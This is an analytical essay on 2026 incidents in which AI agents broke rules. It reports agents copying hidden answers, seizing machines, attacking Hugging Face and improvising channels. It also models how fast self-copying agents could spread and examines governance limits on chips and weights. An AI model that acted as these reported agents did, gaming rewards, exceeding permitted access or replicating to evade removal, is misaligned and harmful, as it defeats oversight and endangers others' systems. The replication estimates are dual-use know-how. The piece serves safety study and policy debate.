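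OpenAI's own findings support much of this. During training, one agent copied a hidden reference answer into its submission and was rewarded. Another was told to give a post a particular timestamp but had no permitted way to set the time, so it took full control of its machine to do it, and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to channels they improvised.

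But the behaviour can be just as worrying if training explains it. OpenAI had not intended to teach its models to break into other companies, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot". On that view, the fact that the agents went past limits they had recognised in pursuit of a score is early evidence of what more capable agents might do.

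Part of the dispute is about the word "rogue". According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. None of the 2026 incidents is known to meet that standard. Newport writes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that many powerful systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, inspire no fear of going rogue. These examples show that capability alone doesn't make an AI go rogue, but AlphaFold, unlike an AI agent, does not choose its own actions on a computer network.

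The more important disagreement is over whether the behaviour would continue after developers repair their tests. If bad tasks and weak security were the main cause, it should almost disappear when agents have solvable tasks, clear prohibitions and normal safeguards. In support of this, OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But a hundredth of 1,200 agents is still 12, and a single agent started the main message board, which had more than 50 users within hours.

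AISI could also repeat its challenges with a list of forbidden actions and count how many agents still took them. The ExploitGym agents on the message board discussed at length the rule about which weakness to use and worked hard to get around it, which is hard to explain as simple confusion. However, their tasks were often impossible, so the same test with solvable tasks would show whether they break rules only when they can't succeed otherwise.

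The strongest evidence for the more worrying reading would be an agent that kept its access, or copied itself, after doing so no longer helped with its task. The records from July suggest narrower aims. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent waited for the service to recover, and another told the board that a credential no longer worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The July investigation did not cover this.

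## Estimates of how fast a population of self-copying agents could grow

No case of AI agents multiplying outside a laboratory has been confirmed, so nobody has measured how fast they would spread. The published estimates take success rates and times from small tests and use simple arithmetic from the study of epidemics to calculate what would happen if the copying continued. People disagree mainly about the inputs, especially how many suitable machines a copy could find and how long it would run before somebody removed it.

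### Copies made and copies removed

In the simplest model, each running copy makes b new copies a day, and people remove copies at a rate d, so the average copy lasts 1/d days. Then

copies after t days = copies at the start × e^((b − d) × t)

reproduction number = b/d

The reproduction number is the number of successors a copy makes per day multiplied by the number of days it lasts. A copy that makes one successor a day but lasts half a day has a reproduction number of 0.5. A population of a thousand such copies would shrink to about 370 after a day and about one after a week. In the table, the rate stays at one successor a day and only the time a copy lasts changes.

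| Average life of a copy | Reproduction number | Doubling time | Time from one copy to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 0.5 | None, the population shrinks | Never |
| 1 day | 1 | None, the population stays level | Never |
| 2 days | 2 | 1.4 days | 28 days |
| 10 days | 10 | 0.8 days | 15 days |
| Nobody removes copies | No limit | 0.7 days | 14 days |

Removing copies faster has a large effect when the reproduction number is close to one, but very little when it is far above one. If copies last a day and a half and defenders halve that time, the reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the population dies out. If copies last ten days and defenders halve that time, the population still reaches a million, only about two days later than it otherwise would.

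The formula gives averages, but a small population can die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random moments, a population that starts from one copy and has a reproduction number of 2 still dies out half the time. If it starts from ten separate copies, the chance of extinction is about 0.1 per cent. A single escaped agent could therefore easily die out, while a population of several hundred copies started deliberately by a criminal would survive.

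### Running out of machines

Every copy needs a suitable machine, and the number of these is limited. If copies choose targets at random, more and more of their attempts reach machines that already run a copy, so growth slows. It stops when new copies appear only as fast as people remove existing ones. With a reproduction number of 2, this happens when copies occupy half of the suitable machines, and with a reproduction number of 10, 90 per cent.

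This assumes that a cleaned machine can be taken over again. If its owner also fixes the weakness that let the agent in, the pool of vulnerable machines shrinks and the outbreak eventually ends. With a reproduction number of 2, about 80 per cent of the machines in the original pool would have run a copy by then.

An agent that can work out for itself how to break into each machine, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, has a larger pool of targets, because fixing one flaw protects only the machines that have no other flaw it can exploit.

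A copy that fails can also try again. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that single attacks are fragile but many copies working at the same time make up for it. Individual agents in the Toronto experiment gained full control in 44 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of three on the same machine would succeed about 82 per cent of the time, but real attempts by copies of one model often fail for the same reason. Retrying probably increases the population's final size more than its growth rate, because a copy that returns to a difficult machine is not attacking easier ones in the meantime.

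### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade built a public simulator using the success rates and replication times from its break-in experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulator each copy makes further copies, and the supply of targets is assumed to be unlimited. With figures for Anthropic's Opus, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which is 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. After another twelve hours at the same pace, there would be 169 million copies.

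Palisade Research measured a success rate of 81 per cent for Opus 4.6. If the simulator used that rate and each copy attacked one target at a time, an attempt would take about 45 minutes. This is plausible because each step in Palisade's chain of four machines took about 54 minutes. The table uses 45 minutes per attempt with the success rates of other agents from the same experiments.

| Agent | Success per attempt | Doubling time | Copies after twelve hours |
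|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, installing Qwen | 81% | 53 minutes | 13,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 1.8 hours | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 3 hours | 16 |
| First generation of its copies | 9% | 6 hours | 4 |
| Second generation of its copies | 6% | 9 hours | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 13,000 does not describe a population that could exist today, because the copies on the new servers would be Qwen models with Qwen's success rate. The copies could instead keep calling Opus over the internet, but Anthropic runs Opus on its own servers and could cut off their access.

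A lower success rate is a weak defence by itself. If targets were unlimited and no copies were removed, it would delay exponential growth but not prevent it. Under those assumptions, Qwen3.6-27B would reach 13,000 copies in about 25 hours, and an agent that succeeds 6 per cent of the time would reach that number in five days.

The assumption about targets affects the estimate much more. Palisade's agents did not have to search for suitable servers. Under those conditions, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would make about ten successors a day, so it would replace itself if it survived a little over two hours. If it had to spend a day finding each target, it would make one successor every three days. Defenders who removed copies within two days would then end the outbreak, but under the simulator's assumptions they would hardly slow it.

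New hardware would not arrive in time to matter either. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the supply of powerful chips is practically fixed over the days or weeks of an outbreak. A population that doubled every 53 minutes would fill 100,000 machines in under 15 hours and a million in under 18.

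### Why a model spreads differently from an ordinary worm

Ordinary worms can spread far faster than anything in these tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts their speed at tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, but doesn't name a particular worm. Infecting thirty thousand machines in ten minutes, for instance, would mean doubling about every 40 seconds. An ordinary worm carries a small program that runs at once if the target is set up as its author expected, whereas an AI agent has to move a very large file and then work out how to run it.

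The weights of Qwen3.5-122B fill about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them would take 16 minutes at a gigabit a second, more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. The population's doubling time can't be much shorter than the transfer time unless a copy sends the file to several machines at once.

A model's size also affects how easily its copies can be removed. Experts told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it needs. This objection is strong for the largest models and for monitored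 networks, but weaker for a model that fits on one chip or a machine that downloads public weights from an ordinary website.

An agent may also be able to spread without copying its model's weights. *Personality self-replicators* reports that small text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, define an agent like OpenClaw, a framework that adds software to a model so that it can act over long periods. These files are over two million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.5-122B and would cross any network in a moment. But each copy needs access to a model hosted elsewhere, through a paid account or a stolen key, and whoever runs that model can withdraw the access. The number of usable accounts, rather than machines, would therefore limit growth.

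The Toronto worm is the closest thing to a measured growth curve. It spread from one machine to about 21 in seven days, a little over four doublings, or one every day and a half. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* infers from the length of these runs that autonomous attacks still need time, but this is doubtful because the researchers had fixed the length at seven days and the network had only 33 machines. The worm may have infected the easy machines early and spent the rest of the week on the others, in which case its initial growth was faster than the average suggests.

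### Paying for machines

Agents could also rent computers instead of breaking into them, in which case their growth would depend on money. METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for agents that spread and maintain themselves without human control. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) sets out a sequence of events in which rogue replicating agents emerge and cause harm.

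The same growth model applies, with income in place of successful attacks. Suppose a copy runs on a chip rented for $2 an hour, so it has to earn $48 a day to keep going, and a new copy needs a month's rent, $1,440, in advance. A copy that earns $60 a day would need 120 days to save this, while one that earns $192 would need ten. In this illustrative case, earning about three times as much makes copying twelve times as fast. If copies earn less than their rent, the population dies out, however skilled the agent is at installing itself.

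As the population grew, more copies would also compete for the same customers, or the same victims if the money came from fraud, so income per copy would fall, much as the number of free machines would. Copies on rented servers have weak points that copies on hijacked machines lack, because someone has to accept their payments and provide the servers.

### Anthropic's experiments with small devices

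A replicator built for household electronics would have neither of these problems, but it would have to run on very weak hardware. Zhou and Freeman examined this possibility for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how the company's models could be dangerous. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) concludes that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

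In one of the work's three main parts, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which according to Tom's Hardware ranged from Apple computers to specialised AI chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when the model passed notes from one generation to the next. A population that kept such notes could get better at copying itself as it spread, even if its weights stayed the same.

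The researchers also ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on the 15 television boxes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains that each box held two of the model's layers. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 1,400 an hour. That is roughly a thousand words an hour, and the model has to write out its reasoning and commands at that speed.

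The third part tested the copying itself on a firewalled network of eight cloud machines. Each ran a program that imitated an Android device, with an open debugging port that required no login. An agent started on the network and had to move from one machine to the next, transfer the files and set up a working model on each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the cycle, even though they could ask a larger model for help.

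GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, though. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. The test therefore shows that a large model can direct the whole sequence under easy conditions, but not that the smaller model left on each device could take the next step.

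Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time completes all ten in 35 per cent of attempts. If it improved to 97 per cent per step, it would complete all ten in 74 per cent of attempts. Fairly small gains could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, as happened with Claude in Palisade's tests.

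### Why the end of 2026

For now, only models too large for the devices can complete the cycle. Zhou and Freeman assume that a replicator needs the general ability of GLM-5.2, measured by Epoch AI's index of general capability, and estimate when a model of up to 30 billion parameters will reach that level. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect small replicators to become possible soon after and call the date a rough estimate, as The Dispute Index notes in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

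The forecast could be wrong about the required capability level as well as the date. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that passed, so the requirement could lie anywhere between its level and that of the strongest open-weight model that failed. A small model might pass with a lower score on the general index if its developer had trained it heavily on system administration. It might also match GLM-5.2's score and still lose track of the steps in a long installation.

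The open port makes the task easier than most real break-ins, and the researchers describe their result as an upper limit on real-world success. However, Centrum.cz reports that some of the cheap boxes in the Kimwolf botnet left the factory with this port open. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes, without needing a language model. Certified Android devices have several layers of protection that these boxes lack.

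### How fast the boxes could multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to have a doubling time of days. Tom's Hardware reports their figures for setting up a model at the speed of the television boxes as 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Setup takes this long because the hardware is slow. Gemma's 71 to 150 hours amount to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which a machine producing 50 tokens a second would finish in 33 to 70 minutes, close to the time Palisade's agents needed.

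The nearest comparison for how quickly copies would be removed is Mirai, a botnet of hijacked household devices that spread in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 74 per cent of its infections were gone after 14 days when nobody notified the owners, and 92 per cent when internet providers quarantined infected customers. If devices drop out at a constant rate, the average infection lasts about 10.4 days without notification and 5.5 days with quarantine. The table combines these durations with Anthropic's setup times.

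| Time to make one copy | Reproduction number without notification | Reproduction number with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (fastest for Qwen3.5-9B) | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 51 hours (slowest for Qwen3.5-9B) | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 71 hours (fastest for Gemma4-26B-A4B) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 150 hours (slowest for Gemma4-26B-A4B) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

On these numbers, a slow replicator would usually still grow, because owners of television boxes take a long time to clean them. But the table overstates this growth because it leaves out failures and the time needed to find a device, break in and move the weights. The 15 boxes were also considerably faster because they shared a local network. Hijacked boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet at every step of the model's calculation.

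Gemma's dependence on 15 boxes is an even greater handicap. If each box lasts 10.4 days on average, the first of the 15 is lost after about 17 hours, long before the group has made a copy. The model then stops unless a spare box can take over the missing layers. A replicator would need spare boxes and a way to replace lost ones with them, and the three experiments included neither. A model small enough for a single box would avoid the problem but would fall further short of GLM-5.2's ability.

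The time needed to fill a fleet depends on whether an agent can reuse its work. A fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 groups of 15 boxes, which is 17 doublings from a single group. If a group could produce a second one in 71 hours, and nobody removed any boxes, the fleet would be complete in about 50 days. If it had to work out the installation again for each of the 15 boxes, each doubling would take 44 days and the fleet about two years. Saving a working script and running it on identical boxes would avoid most of that repeated work. Tom's Hardware describes a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model acts only when something unexpected happens.

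Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years at the fastest setup speed. That figure is the combined work of all the copies, so it makes the threat look more remote than it is. Thousands of copies working in parallel could finish in much less time.

The more serious objection is that the finished fleet could do little. Anthropic estimates that all 133,000 groups together would provide about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A criminal could rent that many chips for $80 an hour, at $2 each, so an attacker who only wanted computing power would have little reason to use the boxes. Their advantage is that nobody could switch them all off from one place, as a cloud company can with rented chips.

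### What critics say the October tests left out

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the model in the experiments had not replicated itself, hacked anything or shown any agency. He thought the researchers had designed the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

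Kurtzer is right about the first two points if they refer to what happened on the network. The controlling model stayed where it was, and no hacking was needed because the port was open. But Palisade and the Toronto group had already shown agents breaking into machines and installing working models on them, so his objection counts more against the October experiment than against the possibility of agents copying themselves. Nobody has tested the full combination, in which one small model breaks in, installs itself on weak hardware and repeats the process from there.

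His point about agency is harder to assess. The researchers started the agent and built the network around its task, so its behaviour is no evidence that a model would spread without being told to. However, a person could give a model that instruction.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei's September warning was much more dramatic than the October paper. He warned that a swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic tried to explain how this could happen when it announced the paper. A rogue swarm could assemble a botnet, resist removal, and break into data centres to grow faster.

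The experiments support only part of this chain. A small replicator that appeared at the end of 2026 and spread at the fastest rate above would reach the size of Kimwolf by the spring of 2027, but it would have only as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. Two million hijacked television boxes can still do damage, for example by flooding websites with traffic, but Kimwolf already had that many and did not take over the internet. For the rest of Amodei's forecast to happen, the swarm would have to get into data centres, where five eight-chip servers would match the computing power of all the boxes. Data centres are better defended than a television box with an open port, and the October tests did not try to enter one.

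Anthropic predicts a future "awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, though it says this prediction goes beyond its experiments. It also expects slow replicators to be an early sign of faster ones that can break into hardened machines or steal access keys for commercial models. It thinks a realistic worst case would combine different models, hardware and methods of spreading. That would avoid some of the limits above, since a few strong copies on good chips could plan while thousands of weak ones searched for targets. No published test has measured how fast such a mixture would grow.

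According to The Indian Express, some experts have rejected the doomsday scenario because models would be hard to move around and would not find enough computing power to run independently. Some of them accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", and others preferred to treat the warning as a hypothetical. Anthropic sells AI and security tools, so it may gain from alarming claims, but its measurements can be checked separately from its motives. Its figures of 0.39 tokens a second and 40 chips in total support the critics as much as the company.

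Progress continued after the October paper. On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index Anthropic used for its projection, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. They also described the test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, which exploit real weaknesses instead of an open port. Both results show that capable models are improving, but the projection will come true only if small models keep up. Fable is a closed model, and neither result comes from a model known to have 30 billion parameters or fewer.

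## Preventing spread by limiting chips, model weights and publication

Once copies of an agent run on thousands of machines, nobody can be sure of removing them all. Many proposals are therefore meant to prevent such spread by limiting who can train a dangerous model, obtain its weights, or learn how to build one. The general argument for such limits applies to any technology that might become both very destructive and easy to use.

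### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And motives vary so much that a few people would destroy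 civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

His main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, idle students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad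 would make the same discovery. After the first explosions, governments could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, though no single person could destroy civilisation.

That example depends on people who want destruction. A dangerous optimiser could also come from a developer who wrongly thinks it is safe, or from one who fears losing a race. So more people might start an AI disaster than would set off a bomb, although careless developers are easier to deter than people who don't mind dying.

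He considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technological development. Stopping all invention would itself be a disaster, but people can delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The second is to change people's motives. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might lower the risk from such easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some of them need only one willing person. The third is preventive policing, which stops individuals before they act, and the fourth is global governance, which makes states cooperate. Some dangers require both, because a pandemic that kills billions could start in a single state that refused to police its citizens.

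### The danger of total surveillance

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes suspicious activity to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

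The obvious objection is that such a system could itself cause a catastrophe. A despot who controlled it could make rebellion impossible, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if the system were built but left switched off, a later government could switch it on, a danger critics call turnkey totalitarianism. The design also depends on AI to interpret the recordings, so an AI system that escaped human control might take over the surveillance system and use it to watch everyone.

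Bostrom replies that engineers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone sees a recording. He adds that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic. Waiting for a clear threat may not work, because the system would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. He also argues that some added risk of totalitarianism could be worth accepting.

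Whether surveillance is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of devastation is 10 per cent and surveillance would halve it. If lasting tyranny would be about as bad, surveillance is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points. Bostrom explicitly gives no overall verdict.

Other writers doubt the premise or want a milder remedy. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to acquire such capabilities. He used to take this hypothesis for granted but now has doubts. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal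 institutions, including markets and open science, without exposing people to irreversible danger.

### Watching chips instead of people

Real nuclear weapons have been easier to contain than the imaginary ones because governments can monitor plutonium and uranium without monitoring everybody. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that computing power can serve the same purpose for AI. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Data centres are also much harder to move across borders than software.

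The strictest detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

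The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have prohibited it.

Since the two governments don't trust each other, much of the plan is about verification:

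1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, mandatory reports and whistleblowers.
2. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory so that nobody can smuggle them away.
3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.
4. Inspectors with continuing access to those buildings check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.
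5. Governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. Inspectors also check that approved training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had broken the ban.

The research ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues think it is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would still allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The coalition would respond to countries outside the agreement first with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a project that continued.

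A secret state project or an open violation could defeat the plan. The data centres would remain, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training quickly. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that supply them might delay training for a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues judged that a more permissive agreement better balanced cost and safety. They acknowledge that the political will for their plan doesn't exist.

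The agreement also deliberately allows people to keep using existing AI, so the small open-weight model that copied itself between rented single-chip machines in Palisade Research's tests would still be available. The plan could prevent outbreaks of much more capable agents, but it would do little about agents that can already spread.

Inspectors, chip registers and lists of researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is far away, people would live under these controls for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

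### Aguirre's caps and licences

Aguirre would allow much larger models, capping training at 10²⁷ operations. He would also limit a system's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his rough conversion is the output of about 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would have to register any training run above 10²⁵ operations.

Part of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor", such as the manufacturer or a group of regulators, could permit a certain amount of computation and then require the owner to ask again. The governor could switch the model off by withholding the next permission. It could also restrict the size of clusters by limiting which chips can connect to each other. Finally, it could check roughly where a chip is. A signal travels no faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message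 within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of remote checks, much as a phone has the hardware that lets Apple lock it after a theft. Scher and colleagues are less confident in remote checks, and their plan starts with inspectors because an owner whose chips nobody has located could refuse the update that installs the checks.

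Computation is only a rough guide to danger, so Aguirre adds licences that depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one needs no permission for training, though regulators might ask for evidence of safety before its release. With two, the developer must register before training and pass independent safety tests before release. With all three, the developer needs approval before training and must later guarantee, among other things, a kill switch that nobody can remove. Systems above either cap are prohibited until countries agree to lift that cap.

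Developers of systems strong in all three would also be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. They could avoid strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Liability gives a company a reason to choose a safer design before regulators have written detailed rules. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and Aguirre accepts that liability alone is unsuitable for preventing one.

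### What a fixed cap allows a few years later

A cap limits computation, while the danger comes from capability. If a capability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C / rᵗ

A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year. To keep permitted capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by r each year.

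The table applies this to the limit of 10²⁴ operations, using the range of estimates for r from studies of algorithmic efficiency. The second column shows how long it would be before a developer could legally train a model as capable as GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The last two columns are for a capability that initially takes exactly 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would need about five years to train it if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

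| Yearly fall in required computation | Years until GPT-5's capability fits under the cap | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 chips after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.8 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 6× | 2.3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 16× | 1.5 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |
| 60× | 1.0 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 12 minutes |

The lower rows extend the trend much too far, because efficiency gains seem smaller for small training runs. But even at 3×, an unmonitored owner could complete in about two months a run that used to take five years. At 6×, the run would also fall below 10²² operations and no longer need approval.

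Scher and colleagues use the 3× figure, the lowest in the table, and point out that progress can also jump with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the required computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A new approach that needed very little computation, like the one Byrnes expects, would make the cap completely ineffective.

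This is the reason for the research ban. If the ban slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.2, it would take about 23 years before a model as capable as GPT-5 could be trained under the cap. The long halt that MIRI's researchers want therefore depends more on stopping the spread of ideas than on counting chips, and ideas are much harder to inspect. Aguirre does not propose a comparable ban on algorithmic research. He concedes that his caps will become harder to maintain, and he would let an international agency lower them.

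Lower caps bring more people under supervision. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, inspectors would have to watch homes and offices as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable either way. The chips would then be as common as the glass in Bostrom's example, and the only remaining way to enforce a cap would be much like his Panopticon.

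### Small, hidden and scattered models

Even before that point, some developers might escape controls designed for large clusters. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions behind those controls the "Big Compute" paradigm. Regulators can supervise large clusters because few companies can afford them, because the size of a training run indicates in advance what a model may be able to do, and because a large data centre is hard to hide. Kembery lists five developments that weaken these advantages: small models, hidden models, augmented models (existing models with added capabilities), decentralised training and open weights.

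Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. On that projection, matching the best model of 2024 would, in 2029, cost about as much as a family car, and reproducing one of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models would cost about $83. If even a tenth of these savings appeared, regulators would have far too many developers to supervise individually. Kembery warns that progress may reach a ceiling and that nobody knows how quickly it will continue.

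Progress on the largest models may also speed up progress on small ones. Future large models may find better algorithms, and Kembery uses the term "slipstream effect" for the way growth at the frontier reduces the computation that everyone else needs. Small models can also be trained on a larger model's outputs, as Microsoft's Phi models partly were. In such cases, Aguirre's accounting rules count the computation used to train the large model towards the small model's total. That would work for a company that keeps honest records, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who collected the outputs secretly.

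Decentralised training spreads one run over many sites. Under MIRI's proposed limit, a group could keep 16 chips in each of 100 buildings. If the 1,600 chips worked together as well as a single cluster, they would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. They would cost about $50 million, which a state or a rich criminal organisation could afford. At present they wouldn't work together nearly that well, because training large models needs very fast connections between chips. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the 16-chip limit even if chips remained as scarce as they are today.

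Kembery still expects controls on computing power to be useful for the largest models. For smaller models, he favours rules on access to models, oversight of scattered computing power, and better information security.

### Protecting the weights

A cap on training also fails if somebody steals a finished model. Aguirre therefore wants regulators to assume that even closed models will spread, unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

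Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing bandwidth can make them slow to copy out of a data centre. At a gigabit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a megabit a second, it would take 93 days, and staff would have time to notice. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, and require two employees to authorise any copy.

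These measures fail if an intruder can change the rules that enforce them. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident gained administrator rights in its research systems. Protection against theft therefore has to work against a spy, an employee or the model itself with that level of access. Small models are harder to protect because a thief can move them quickly. Security at one company also doesn't stop another from publishing a similar model a few months later.

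### Whether to publish openly

AI Frontiers reports that removing the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* considers openly releasing very powerful AI an even worse plan than relying on built-in safeguards. The licensing system Aguirre proposes therefore would not exempt open-weight models, and regulators would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can.

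The case for openness is stronger than it appears from these arguments. Much of the public evidence about self-copying agents exists because outsiders could download models and test them. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Small open models can also run on a user's own device, which protects privacy, and Kembery adds that they may be easier to audit.

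AI Frontiers replies that the United States and its allies already have leading virologists and security experts, so they gain little when everyone else has equally good AI. This is true of a large government, but a hospital or a small country has no such experts and might gain a lot.

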